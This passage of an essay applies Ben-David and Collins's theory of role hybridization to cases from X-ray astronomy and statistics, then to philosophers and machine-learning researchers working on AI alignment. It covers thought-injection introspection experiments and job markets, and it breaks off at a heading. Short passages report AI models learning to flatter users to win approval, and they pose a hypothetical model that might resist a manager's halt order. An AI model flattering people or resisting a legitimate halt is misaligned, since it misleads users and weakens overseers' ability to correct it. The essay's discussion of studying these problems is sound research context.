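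X-ray astronomy began in much the same way. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays from space, so nobody could detect them from the ground. In 1962 Riccardo Giacconi, Bruno Rossi and two colleagues used a rocket to find the first source of X-rays beyond the solar system. Giacconi worked for a private company that did government contracts, and both he and Rossi had a background in cosmic-ray physics. That field had lost much of its appeal to particle physicists, who could now produce fast particles in accelerators. Government spending on rockets and satellites gave physicists an obvious reason to move, and the historian Richard Hirsh called his chapter on the newcomers in *Glimpsing an invisible universe* "Migrants and money".

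In 1983, Hirsh and the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used X-ray astronomy to test the belief that marginal scientists produce more than their share of innovations. Writers had supported the belief with famous examples and defined "marginal" in different ways, such as being young, new to the field or outside the leading universities. Gieryn and Hirsh applied several of these definitions to the field's scientists, and compared those who had contributed innovations with those who had not. They found no good evidence that marginal scientists innovated more.

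The famous examples lack a comparison group. Suppose a new field has fifty scientists, forty of whom came from other fields, and ten of the fifty make an important discovery. If eight of the ten are migrants, then migrants did no better than anyone else, because they also make up 80 percent of the field. A historian who looks only at the discoverers would be struck by how many came from outside and would miss this.

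Several definitions of marginality make the belief still easier to confirm. If each of five definitions covers 30 percent of scientists, and the definitions are independent of one another, the chance that a scientist is marginal by at least one is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

A historian who may choose the definition after choosing the discoverer will therefore succeed about five times in six, whoever the discoverer is.

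The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton disputed Gieryn and Hirsh's negative result in the same journal in 1984, and a study of one small specialty cannot show whether the result holds across science. The result also does not contradict Ben-David and Collins's main claim, which concerns why a new role arises. A migrant may create a role without being cleverer or more original than the people he joins. The result does weaken the outsider thesis that Ben-David started from in 1960. His examples, Pasteur and Freud, are the kind that Gieryn and Hirsh distrusted.

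### Statistics at Columbia

Methods can also spread between fields when almost nobody moves between them. In 1994 the sociologists Charles Camic and Yu Xie studied how four subjects at Columbia University in New York adopted statistics between 1890 and 1915. They interpreted the work of the leading professor in each subject in light of his department's situation: Cattell in psychology, Franz Boas in anthropology, Franklin Giddings in sociology and Henry Moore in economics.

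Camic and Xie describe these subjects as newcomers with a dilemma. A new discipline has to resemble the established sciences for the university to take it seriously, but differ enough from its neighbours to justify a separate department. Statistics met both needs, since it looked scientific and each professor could use it in his own way. Cattell measured differences between individuals, as Galton had done. Boas measured bodies and used the variation within each group to attack crude claims about racial types. Giddings wanted to count social facts, and Moore studied how prices and output move together.

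Boas comes closest to being a role hybrid. He earned his doctorate in physics in Germany, with a thesis on the colour of water, and came to anthropology through geography. The other three did not come from mathematics or the natural sciences, and they took up statistics after choosing their subjects, so no mathematician brought the method into their fields.

The status condition applies here in an altered form. High regard for natural science influenced all four men through the university that employed them. They were imitating a respected group to which three of them had never belonged. Dorothy Ross explained the German philosophers in the same way. Competition also matters, but here departments compete for recognition in a university with limited room.

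This did not produce a separate job of statistician at Columbia until long afterwards. Students still learned the method because it became part of training in economics and psychology. At Chicago, for example, Moore's student Henry Schultz continued his teacher's statistical work on demand. Ben-David and Collins would call this idea hybridization and would probably not expect it to last. It lasted because the four subjects already had posts for people to fill.

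### Complaints from the top

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), Frickel and Gross set out to explain change across all fields of scholarship, drawing on the sociology of ideas, social studies of science and research on social movements. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or line of thought against resistance from other scholars. They illustrated their propositions with successful and failed cases, but did not test the propositions on a sample. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with Frickel, summarises the theory.

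According to Frickel and Gross, a movement is more likely to begin when high-status scholars have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. Its later success depends on jobs and other resources, places to recruit such as laboratories and graduate programmes, and whether its members present their ideas in a way that appeals to the wider field.

Ben-David and Collins's 1966 article began with a junior man who could not get a chair. Frickel and Gross start from nearly the opposite position. They expect the junior man to be careful, because the people he might offend will decide whether he gets a chair. An established professor can risk a quarrel, and others will listen to his complaint. Frickel's book on genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals damage genes, gives an example. Alexander Hollaender, who had long directed the biology division of a large government laboratory at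 Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took the lead in founding a society for the subject in 1969.

Several of the people who created posts for psychologists also had secure positions. Stumpf had a chair at twenty-five, Beaunis left a chair of physiology to run the Paris laboratory, and James had Harvard's support. Wundt at Heidelberg in 1871 is the clearest exception, but he was a full professor by the time he founded his laboratory. The two accounts may describe different moments in one career, since a shortage of posts can lead someone to change fields, and a chair then gives him the freedom to do something new.

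A historian can too easily make both theories fit, because almost any founder looks senior if the movement is dated late and junior if it is dated early. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog essay, treats the work of Frickel and Gross as a good example of explanation by social mechanisms, the processes by which one condition helps to produce another. On this reading, a historian can use the propositions to decide what to look for in a given case, but not to determine how often senior complaint, rather than junior frustration, comes first.

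### Between the university and the firm

In a lecture in Munich on science as a vocation, Max Weber told students that it was a matter of luck whether a Privatdozent ever became a full professor. Lam (2019), in *Science as a vocation?*, applies his remark to the present. She argues that people now compete for permanent academic posts over a much longer part of their lives, in what she calls extended entry tournaments. Some become trapped in one temporary contract after another. Others, whom Lam calls hybrid academics, combine work at a university with work in a company, a think tank or the arts.

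Her argument rests on her own research into academic scientists and artists and on other people's studies. In earlier work with André de Campos, she had distinguished young scientists who stay on as "extended apprentices" from "runaway apprentices", who look for alternatives such as a post between science and business. The competition condition is easy to recognise here, and it may fit the present better than the 1860s. But the people concerned often stay in their original field and hold two positions at once, which is the older kind of role conflict that Ben-David and Collins wanted to distinguish from role hybridization.

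Scientists with two roles can also protect themselves from the conflict between them. Sanjay Jain, Gerard George and Mark Maltarich interviewed university scientists who were commercialising their research and reported in 2009 that these scientists typically kept a central academic identity and added a secondary commercial one. They delegated some commercial tasks and kept the rest from interfering with their academic work. Scientists who can separate their roles this way have less need to create a new role that combines them.

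Lam nevertheless finds that hybrids change their workplaces because they want recognition on both sides. Some scientist-entrepreneurs have pressed universities to accept patents as scientific credit. Artists who teach at universities campaigned against a system that valued only written scholarship, and British universities now offer doctorates that accept audio-visual work. Lam's study of these artists appeared in *Human Relations* in 2020. The doctorate is the best evidence in her material of a lasting role, since it lets students qualify as artist-researchers without repeating the earlier artists' campaign.

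For "The rise of multiple institutional affiliations in academia" (2021), Hanna Hottenrott, Michael Rose and Cornelia Lawson examined some 22 million articles by more than 15 million authors in 40 countries. The share of authors who listed more than one institution rose from about 10 percent in 1996 to 16 percent in 2019. The researchers linked the timing in several countries to new schemes that made universities compete for research money, so institutions may be driving the change as much as anxious individuals are. However, about 60 percent of the double affiliations joined two academic institutions, and those authors have two employers but one role.

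A post designed as a hybrid does not remove the strain either. In *When creativity gets you fired*, Vogelgsang (2022) found that professionals whose task is to innovate in hybrid organisations, where they face competing institutional demands, resort to subversion. Ben-David and Collins expected a person caught between two sets of standards to create a new role, but Vogelgsang's professionals had already been given one and still had to work around it.

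### The cases side by side

| Case | Did people change posts? | Did competition or status push them? | Did a new role with successors result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteriology: Pasteur | Mostly changed problems | Not competition; status possibly | Yes, through the Institut Pasteur |
| Psychoanalysis: Freud | Yes, from physiology to medical practice | Both | Yes, outside the universities |
| Sociology of science: Fleck | No; he stayed in bacteriology | His position as an outsider | No |
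| Philosophy: Mach, Schlick | Yes, from physics | Status; no sign of competition for Mach | Partly; specialists within philosophy |
| Radio astronomy | Not at first; physics departments kept them | Neither; technique and equipment drew them | Yes |
| X-ray astronomy | Often, from other parts of physics | Mainly new money and a fading older field | Yes |
| Statistics at Columbia | Only Boas came from a natural science | Status, and competition between departments | No; existing roles gained a method |
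| Movements in Frickel and Gross | Not required | Complaints by established scholars | Varies; depends partly on jobs |
| Hybrid academics | They often hold two positions | Competition, for many | In places, such as the audio-visual doctorate |

The competition condition applies least well to other sciences. It clearly fits Freud and many of Lam's hybrids, but physicists went into astronomy because there was work for them to do there, and Pasteur and Mach already had chairs. The status condition fits somewhat better if it covers the wish to impress employers as well as to keep the respect of old colleagues. It then explains the professors at Columbia, who had no old colleagues in natural science to please, but it also becomes a more ordinary claim about prestige.

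The claim that new work lasts when someone can inherit it as a job holds up best. Pasteur and Fleck both brought the standards of one occupation into another. Pasteur's successors had an institute with salaries and a training course, while Fleck's would have had to begin as he did, in their spare time while working in a bacteriological laboratory. The job need not be new, though. Statistics at Columbia spread through existing posts for economists and psychologists, just as German professors taught experimental psychology for decades from chairs of philosophy.

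## Who does philosophical work on AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. Most of it concerns large language models, programs trained first to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The people who build these models mostly studied computer science, mathematics or physics, but they keep running into problems that philosophers worked on long before there were computers. By late 2026, machine-learning researchers, philosophers who had joined AI companies and institutes, and a few mixed teams were working on these problems.

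### Five questions

Developers have to decide how a model should answer people who disagree about morals. Assisted dying is legal in some countries and a crime in others, and users in any of them may ask the same model whether a doctor should help a patient to die. Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that it is harder to settle who chooses a model's values than to make the model follow them, according to Huxiu's Chinese profile of him, *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026). He also thought that current training methods suit some moral theories better than others. Developers typically score a model's answers and adjust the model to raise the score. This suits utilitarianism, which adds up benefits and harms, but it fits rights less well, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total.

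A model that acts for people also needs some policy on when to defer to them. Suppose a model is paying a company's suppliers and a manager orders it to stop halfway, although it calculates that stopping will do harm. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave in such cases. For now, it ranks not undermining human oversight above acting ethically in general, because training is imperfect and a model may have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. The model's confidence in its own reasoning is no safeguard, because a model with bad values could be just as confident. Askell and colleagues ask the model not to work against people who legitimately act as a check on it, which falls short of blind obedience. The model must therefore accept a halt even when it is right and the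 manager is wrong.

It is also unclear what would count as belief or deception in a model. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France may answer "Rome" after reading a document that says so. It lied only if it believed "Paris" all along, and there is no agreed way to tell. Researchers have tried to measure which answer is stronger inside the model and then asked the model to predict the result, treating success as a sign that it can examine its own beliefs. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict. The classifier chose the right category out of three 50 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 42 to 54 percent for the models. The models may therefore have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

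That result is relevant to whether models can introspect at all. A model asked how it added two numbers may describe carrying the one, as taught in school, even if its internal calculation was quite different.

Finally, a model might matter morally. In February 2026 an AI agent that called itself Aris emailed the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin about its inner life, writing, "I genuinely don't know if there's something it's like to be me." According to Faisal's *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (2026), the exchange ended almost at once because the agent ran out of the computing budget its owner had set. If Aris had experiences, ending them might have been wrong. But a program that learned from human writing would probably produce such sentences whether or not it had experiences, and Shevlin has argued that people may never be able to tell. Eric Schwitzgebel,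 a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, works on what people ought to do if they can't tell (*Does AI Dream of Electric Sheep?*, UCR Magazine, 2026).

### Philosophers in companies and institutes

The fullest list of philosophers doing this work is *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a post on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession. Readers extended the list in the comments. The table includes some of the people on the list, and Shevlin.

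| Person | Post in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Head of personality alignment, Anthropic | Philosophy doctorate, New York University, 2018; then OpenAI |
| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic | Philosophy |
| Jackson Kernion | Head of the human feedback programme, Anthropic | Philosophy |
| Ben Levinstein | Anthropic | Associate professor of philosophy, University of Illinois |
| Harvey Lederman | Anthropic, on "alignment and character" | Philosophy department, University of Texas |
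| Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind, since 2017 | Political theory |
| Henry Shevlin | "Philosopher", Google DeepMind, since May | Research centre on the future of intelligence, Cambridge |
| Robert Long | Executive director, Eleos AI | Philosophy; earlier the Center for AI Safety |
| Ken Archer | Product lead in responsible AI, Microsoft | Dissertation on phenomenology and AI |

The details on Askell come from Wikipedia's *Amanda Askell*. Some of the details on Kernion and Archer come from *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026), an account of a Harvard panel in September.

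*Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reported in July that a growing number of AI laboratories were hiring from philosophy. Daily Nous and its readers name about a dozen philosophers at Anthropic and Google, which fits that claim, but they could only name people they had heard of, and the list doesn't show how fast the number is growing. The terms also differ from one philosopher to the next. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that Levinstein would leave his university in the autumn after a period on leave. Lisa Miracchi Titus, now at Meta, had already given up a tenured post at the University of Pennsylvania, but Lederman planned to go on teaching at New York University. The podcast Prosthetic Gods' *Are Chatbots Conscious?* introduces Shevlin as both DeepMind's first in-house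 philosopher and an associate director of his Cambridge centre.

Shevlin was probably not the first philosopher at DeepMind, since Gabriel had worked there for nine years when Shevlin was hired. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* reported Shevlin's job title as "Philosopher", and he may be the first to have that title. Cycorp, which spent decades trying to write common sense down in formal logic, had earlier hired philosophers as "ontological engineers".

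Claude's constitution is the clearest example of philosophers and machine-learning researchers working together. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026 with Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors. The other people it names are Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher who studies how neural networks work internally, Jared Kaplan, a former physicist who co-founded the company, and Holden Karnofsky, who came from philanthropy. It also credits "several Claude models". Askell, Olah and Kaplan had earlier worked together on *Constitutional AI*, a method of training a model to criticise its own answers against written principles.

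The constitution is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it directly in training, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. Its wording can therefore affect what the model does, which is rarely true of a philosophy paper. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to teach good judgement rather than fixed rules, partly because they think a rule can teach a model more than intended. If they trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the user no good, it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person it was helping. They admit that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for manipulative users to get around, so they keep a few absolute prohibitions.

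Gabriel's question of who chooses the values remains open for Claude's constitution, because one company wrote it and can change it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz proposed in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic always consult Askell and the latest large Claude model about changes, and announce publicly whenever it overrides either of them.

At DeepMind, Gabriel's group has worked on why models flatter people. When a model learns to win users' approval, flattery may be the easiest way to get it. Huxiu reports that this work influenced how Google trains its Gemini models. It also reports that DeepMind staff judge a model's behaviour using the group's framework, which weighs the interests of the user, the developer, society and the AI system.

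The smallest groups study whether models matter morally. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024 to work on what it calls model welfare, and that year he wrote a report on the subject with Long and several other philosophers. Eleos AI, a nonprofit that Long directs, studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems and employs another philosopher, Patrick Butlin. Geoff Keeling, who has a philosophy doctorate from Bristol, works on AI welfare at Google.

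Some philosophers also enter the field through fellowships. The Future of Life Foundation sponsors fellowships on AI, and Paul de Font-Reaulx, a graduate student in philosophy, has held one. Other philosophers do piecework. Samuel Elgin commented on the Daily Nous post that he gives a model a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points of its argument and sends the company his assessment. He said the programming was completely beyond him.

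### Injecting a thought

Machine-learning researchers have made the most progress on introspection, because they can alter a model's internal state and then ask the model about it. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, did this in a 2025 study, published as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey first looked for the list that corresponds to a particular word. He prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for many other words. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but if they had only three, "dust" might give (3, 1, 5) and the other words might average (2, 1, 1). The difference, (1, 0, 4), would then stand for dust.

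He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials he added the word's list to the activations while the model read the question and answered:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the model's own list, v is the word's list and α is the strength of the injection. At strength 2, the dust injection would add (2, 0, 8).

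An answer counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought, named the right word, made the claim before using the word, and wrote coherently. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own text. A second model graded the answers.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials across 50 words. None of Anthropic's public models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3 percent, far below 20. However, the 20 percent figure is for the most favourable layer and strength, and Lindsey stresses that failure was the norm. In one trial with the word "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

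To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey made the same injections while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Injected lists of random numbers had to be far larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered something about its own state, not just been pushed towards a word. The experiment gives good evidence on the causal requirements, but Lindsey concedes that it does not directly demonstrate the last requirement, which is the closest to what philosophers usually mean by introspection.

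### Replications and objections

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment on models whose internals are public. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the basic finding in Qwen-32B. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 words and two of the largest open models. Lederman is the philosopher Anthropic hired a few months later, and Kyle Mahowald is a linguist.

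The Qwen model that Lederman and Mahowald tested detected injections in up to 54 percent of usable answers, depending on the layer, but named the right word in at most 14 percent. The wrong word was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. They concluded that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They compare this with the view of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

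Some of the detections may not be genuine either. In one setting, injections led the same model to claim in 29 percent of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16 percent to answer yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still believe the effect is real, because at the layers they relied on, the model claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made these absurd claims.

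Singh and colleagues, at New York University's Center for Data Science, raised a different objection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers cannot show which one the model is reporting. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result also labelled many of these trials as injections. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, one did little better than chance and the other mostly answered that nothing had happened.

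Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as states. They base this requirement on philosophical theories that treat introspection as an inner sense or as a thought about a thought. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers grew too large would often be right, but it would not be examining itself. Singh and colleagues conclude that the experiments leave models' ability to introspect unproven, not that models lack it.

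Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, partly answer this. They kept the text fixed, changed the model's state at one of ten positions in it, or at none, and asked the model to name the position. Three models averaged 44, 54 and 66 percent correct, against 10 percent for guessing. These figures overstate the models' general accuracy, because the researchers tested only the words on which each model had done best in preliminary trials. Random changes of the same size did not work, so the models were not just reacting to the size of the change. The researchers also traced the answers to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. When they redirected these heads to a different position, the models most often reported that position.

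Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspective access if the change is internal and the report depends on it in the right way, so they reject the claim that detection is an alternative to introspection. This disagreement is about a concept. Similarly, physiologists and philosophers could agree on the 90 milliseconds in Donders's choice experiment and disagree about whether that interval measured an act of choice.

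An experiment can still show how much we can infer from a model's success at reporting on itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find it from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model guessed at chance, 11.1 percent. By the end of training, the model had reached 89.6 percent. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2 percent. The altered sentence is so easy to detect from the activations that a model could learn to report it without any wider access to its own workings, such as the reasons for its answers.

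The results also depend on wording. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and measured how often a model reported an injected concept as injected rather than as something in the picture. Removing one sentence from the prompt cut this rate from 34.7 to 10 percent, and reversing the order of the two answers cut it to zero, so the ability is at best fragile.

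Other methods give no clearer answer, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Jobs in the two fields

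The best data on pay in machine learning come from a study that links publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Its abstract, in Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026), reports that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of the study, reports that researchers who left universities for good gained 63 percent in earnings relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65 percent fewer papers a year.

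The most famous offers are individual cases. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) covered a run of departures in June, including Nobel laureate John Jumper's move from DeepMind to Anthropic, and described companies as placing extraordinary value on very few people. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) found that companies were also pursuing people with new doctorates. This is strong evidence of demand at the top, but it does not show the odds for an average graduate.

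Philosophers face a much tighter job market. *Secondary job cycle January June 2024*, an analysis on a philosophy blog, found that new philosophy doctorates outnumbered advertised junior jobs from 2014 to 2022, and that the gap was growing. The market does not seem to have collapsed since 2022, as Jennings (2026), in *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, found permanent academic placement steady in a survey completed at the end of 2025. In late 2026 PhilJobs, the main listing site, showed 278 open jobs of all ranks.

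AI has become a larger part of that market. *AI and jobs in academic philosophy*, on the same blog, found that the share of PhilJobs posts related to AI rose from about 1 percent in 2013 to 16 percent in 2025. These figures may be too high, because the author used a language model to search the advertisements and included terms as broad as "robotics".

Daily Nous gives no salaries for the philosophers at AI companies, so their pay cannot be compared with the machine-learning researchers' pay. Getting one of these jobs may also require skills that philosophy departments seldom teach. One reader of the Daily Nous list, who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, wrote that most of the openings he found at AI firms called for hands-on programming.

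## Whether machine-learning researchers in alignment fit the pattern

Ben-David and Collins (1966) wrote about two subjects in nineteenth-century universities, and no sociologist seems to have applied their argument to AI alignment. The closest study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an ethnography of a community that meets on web forums, advises its members on careers, makes forecasts about AI and shares a few ideas about threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed and colleagues ask how this community sustains itself, whereas Ben-David and Collins asked why someone leaves one field for another and what they take with them.

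Whether machine-learning researchers in alignment fit the pattern depends on which field they entered. Wundt entered philosophy. A machine-learning researcher who takes up alignment may have moved towards academic philosophy, whose questions they now work on, or towards the alignment community, which formed mostly outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces much of that community to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on dangers such as self-improving AI. Established academics joined slowly. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips whatever the consequences, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley.

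### Did machine learning have the higher standing?

Machine learning ranks far above academic philosophy in pay and funding. While AI companies were competing for researchers, the philosophy programme at Dundee was at risk of closure, and Times Higher Education's *The AI era is exactly the wrong time* argued for keeping it. The gap in standing is clear for researchers but not for everyone with a computing degree. The article cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put 2024 unemployment among new American graduates at 7 percent in computer science and 5.1 percent in philosophy.

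The status condition fits the alignment community quite well. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Researchers who took it up ten years ago risked their reputations, so they had good reason to keep running experiments that others in machine learning would recognise as competent.

But habit explains this just as well. A researcher who knows how to alter a network's internal activations will probably use that skill on any question. Better evidence that status influences researchers' choice of methods comes from people who started on the conceptual side. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, an essay on a forum for alignment researchers, recalls that the foundation Open Philanthropy and others pushed them hard to engage with machine learning's way of thinking. The essay's author also pushed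 them to do this and now calls it a significant mistake, because it exposed new ideas to criticism too early. These researchers were adopting the methods of a more respected field, much as Müller and Ebbinghaus did, rather than bringing their old methods into a less respected one.

### Were the researchers blocked?

The competition condition fails for academic philosophy, because moving there from machine learning would not improve a researcher's chances of a job. Fortune reported in 2025 that most doctoral students in AI could choose among jobs in universities, technology and finance, and that one student with no professional experience had left a doctorate at Chicago for an offer in the high six figures. Jennings found that of 6,314 people who took philosophy doctorates between 2014 and 2024, 40 percent had permanent academic posts, 34 percent had temporary ones and 17 percent worked outside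 academia.

By Ben-David and Collins's reasoning, a researcher in this position stays in his field and studies the other field's questions in his own way. That describes most machine-learning work on introspection. Lindsey worked in an AI company's interpretability team, and Singh and colleagues worked in a centre for data science. The theory correctly predicts this, but the prediction is an easy one because most people stay in their own field most of the time.

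The alignment community is a harder test of the pattern. Ten years ago it had few jobs and little standing, so well-qualified researchers had strong career reasons to stay away, but some joined anyway. In the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher who initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk is surprised that so few people in AI took up the subject out of intellectual curiosity, although its problems were new and fundamental. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join. The belief that AI was dangerous seems to have motivated them more than career prospects did. People tend to simplify such stories in hindsight, as the legends about Wundt show, but the early field's low pay and prestige make this account believable.

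Blocked careers may matter more for people without doctorates. Fortune reports that ordinary programming jobs are scarce because language models now write much of the code at many companies. A computing graduate who can't find such a job might take an alignment fellowship instead. He would be leaving a crowded occupation but would bring few research methods with him.

### Posts and successors

Philosophy departments have been advertising posts that a machine-learning researcher could in principle fill. Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026) reported that more than 20 percent of advertisements mentioned AI in June. The underlying analysis, Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, found that junior posts have made up more than half of these jobs since 2015. Lassiter estimates an error of 10 to 15 percent in the count for any one year, too small to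 affect the trend.

The philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, expects many weak appointments because few philosophers have real expertise in AI. One could answer that nobody has had long to acquire expertise in generative AI. But if expertise were the departments' main concern, they could hire machine-learning researchers and let them learn philosophy on the job, as Zurich did with Wundt, and there is no sign that they do. A modern department usually expects a doctorate in philosophy and could rarely match an AI company's pay.

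People who want to follow today's alignment researchers into the field have more established ways to do so. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that the field had workshops at larger meetings but no conference of its own. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) called AI safety an academic discipline and argued that it should also include work on bias, misinformation and privacy. MATS, a research programme, places newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. The University of York trains doctoral students in safe AI and teaches a master's course in the philosophy of AI, according to its article *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

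Other programmes train philosophers. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer school that teaches graduate students in ethics and the philosophy of science about AI and computation. A teacher at the University of Guelph told Daily Nous that his university had created a master's degree in AI ethics to place graduates in jobs outside academia.

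Alignment researchers' common standards are less well established. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require them to share their materials and report how they tried to make a system misbehave in testing. It argues that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that outsiders need a way to check its claims. German psychologists quarrelled over method for decades, so disagreement about standards does not show that the role is missing. But it does mean that newcomers learn what counts as good work largely from whoever supervises them.

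### Three readings

Alignment researchers may be a new kind of role hybrid. On this reading, people from machine learning entered a small, low-status community, kept their experimental methods, and applied them to questions about belief, deference and value that the community had only discussed. "Alignment researcher" is now a job title, and a student can prepare for it without first becoming a philosopher or spending years on other kinds of machine learning. Such a role can arise without a shortage of posts in the old field, as happened in bacteriology and radio astronomy.

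The reading is weakest on whether alignment research is a separate job from other machine-learning research. *What just happened?*, a later essay on the same forum, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable, and that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If so, an alignment researcher at a large company is a machine-learning researcher with a particular interest. However, the essay's argument is about what the research led to, and two roles can stay separate while each helps the other, as when physiologists benefited from psychologists' work on the senses.

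Alternatively, machine-learning researchers may be engaged in idea hybridization, taking ideas from philosophy without creating a new role. Singh and colleagues drew on philosophical theories of introspection but remained machine-learning researchers. Such borrowing can last without a new role, as it did with statistics at Columbia. This is the simplest reading of the work on introspection, but it fits less well with the teams, fellowships and doctoral programmes that exist for alignment itself.

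In the third case the movement runs the other way, and philosophers with poor academic prospects go to AI companies. The share of philosophy PhDs known to work outside academia rose from 12 percent in Jennings's previous survey to 17 percent in the latest. The two samples largely overlap, so the rise amounts to about 300 people. Technology is the second most common destination, after education. Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS*, which covers graduates from 2021 to 2026, reports that specialists in language, mind, knowledge, logic and science find permanent posts less often than specialists in ethics, politics and the history of philosophy. Questions about what a model believes fall within the first group of fields.

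AI companies have so far hired far too few philosophers to provide a general alternative to academic jobs. If a dozen philosophers work at Anthropic and Google, they equal about 0.2 percent of Jennings's graduates, and even ten times as many would be 2 percent. The philosopher Luciano Floridi described the departures from philosophy departments as a "haemorrhaging". Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) rejected this as nonsense, pointing out that philosophy doctorates still far outnumber jobs. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has said that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, but the remark York quotes gives no figure. In *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, Kagan, a philosopher who has worked at several technology firms, also finds the new career path less clear than the newspapers suggest.

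Several of the best-known recruits, including Titus, Levinstein and Lederman, already had university posts and were not blocked. Other recruits may still have had blocked careers. Colleagues compiled the list from memory, and people who left philosophy after years of failed applications are less likely to appear on it.

The status condition also predicts that these philosophers, who are moving into the more respected field, will adopt its habits and gradually stop working as philosophers. So far the visible ones have not. Claude's constitution and Elgin's assessments of models' arguments are recognisably philosophers' work, and the companies wanted them for that reason. Dorothy Ross's idea that a specialty gives a candidate an advantage explains their continuing to work as philosophers better than a wish to keep the respect of former colleagues does.

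### Philosophers' letters and complaints

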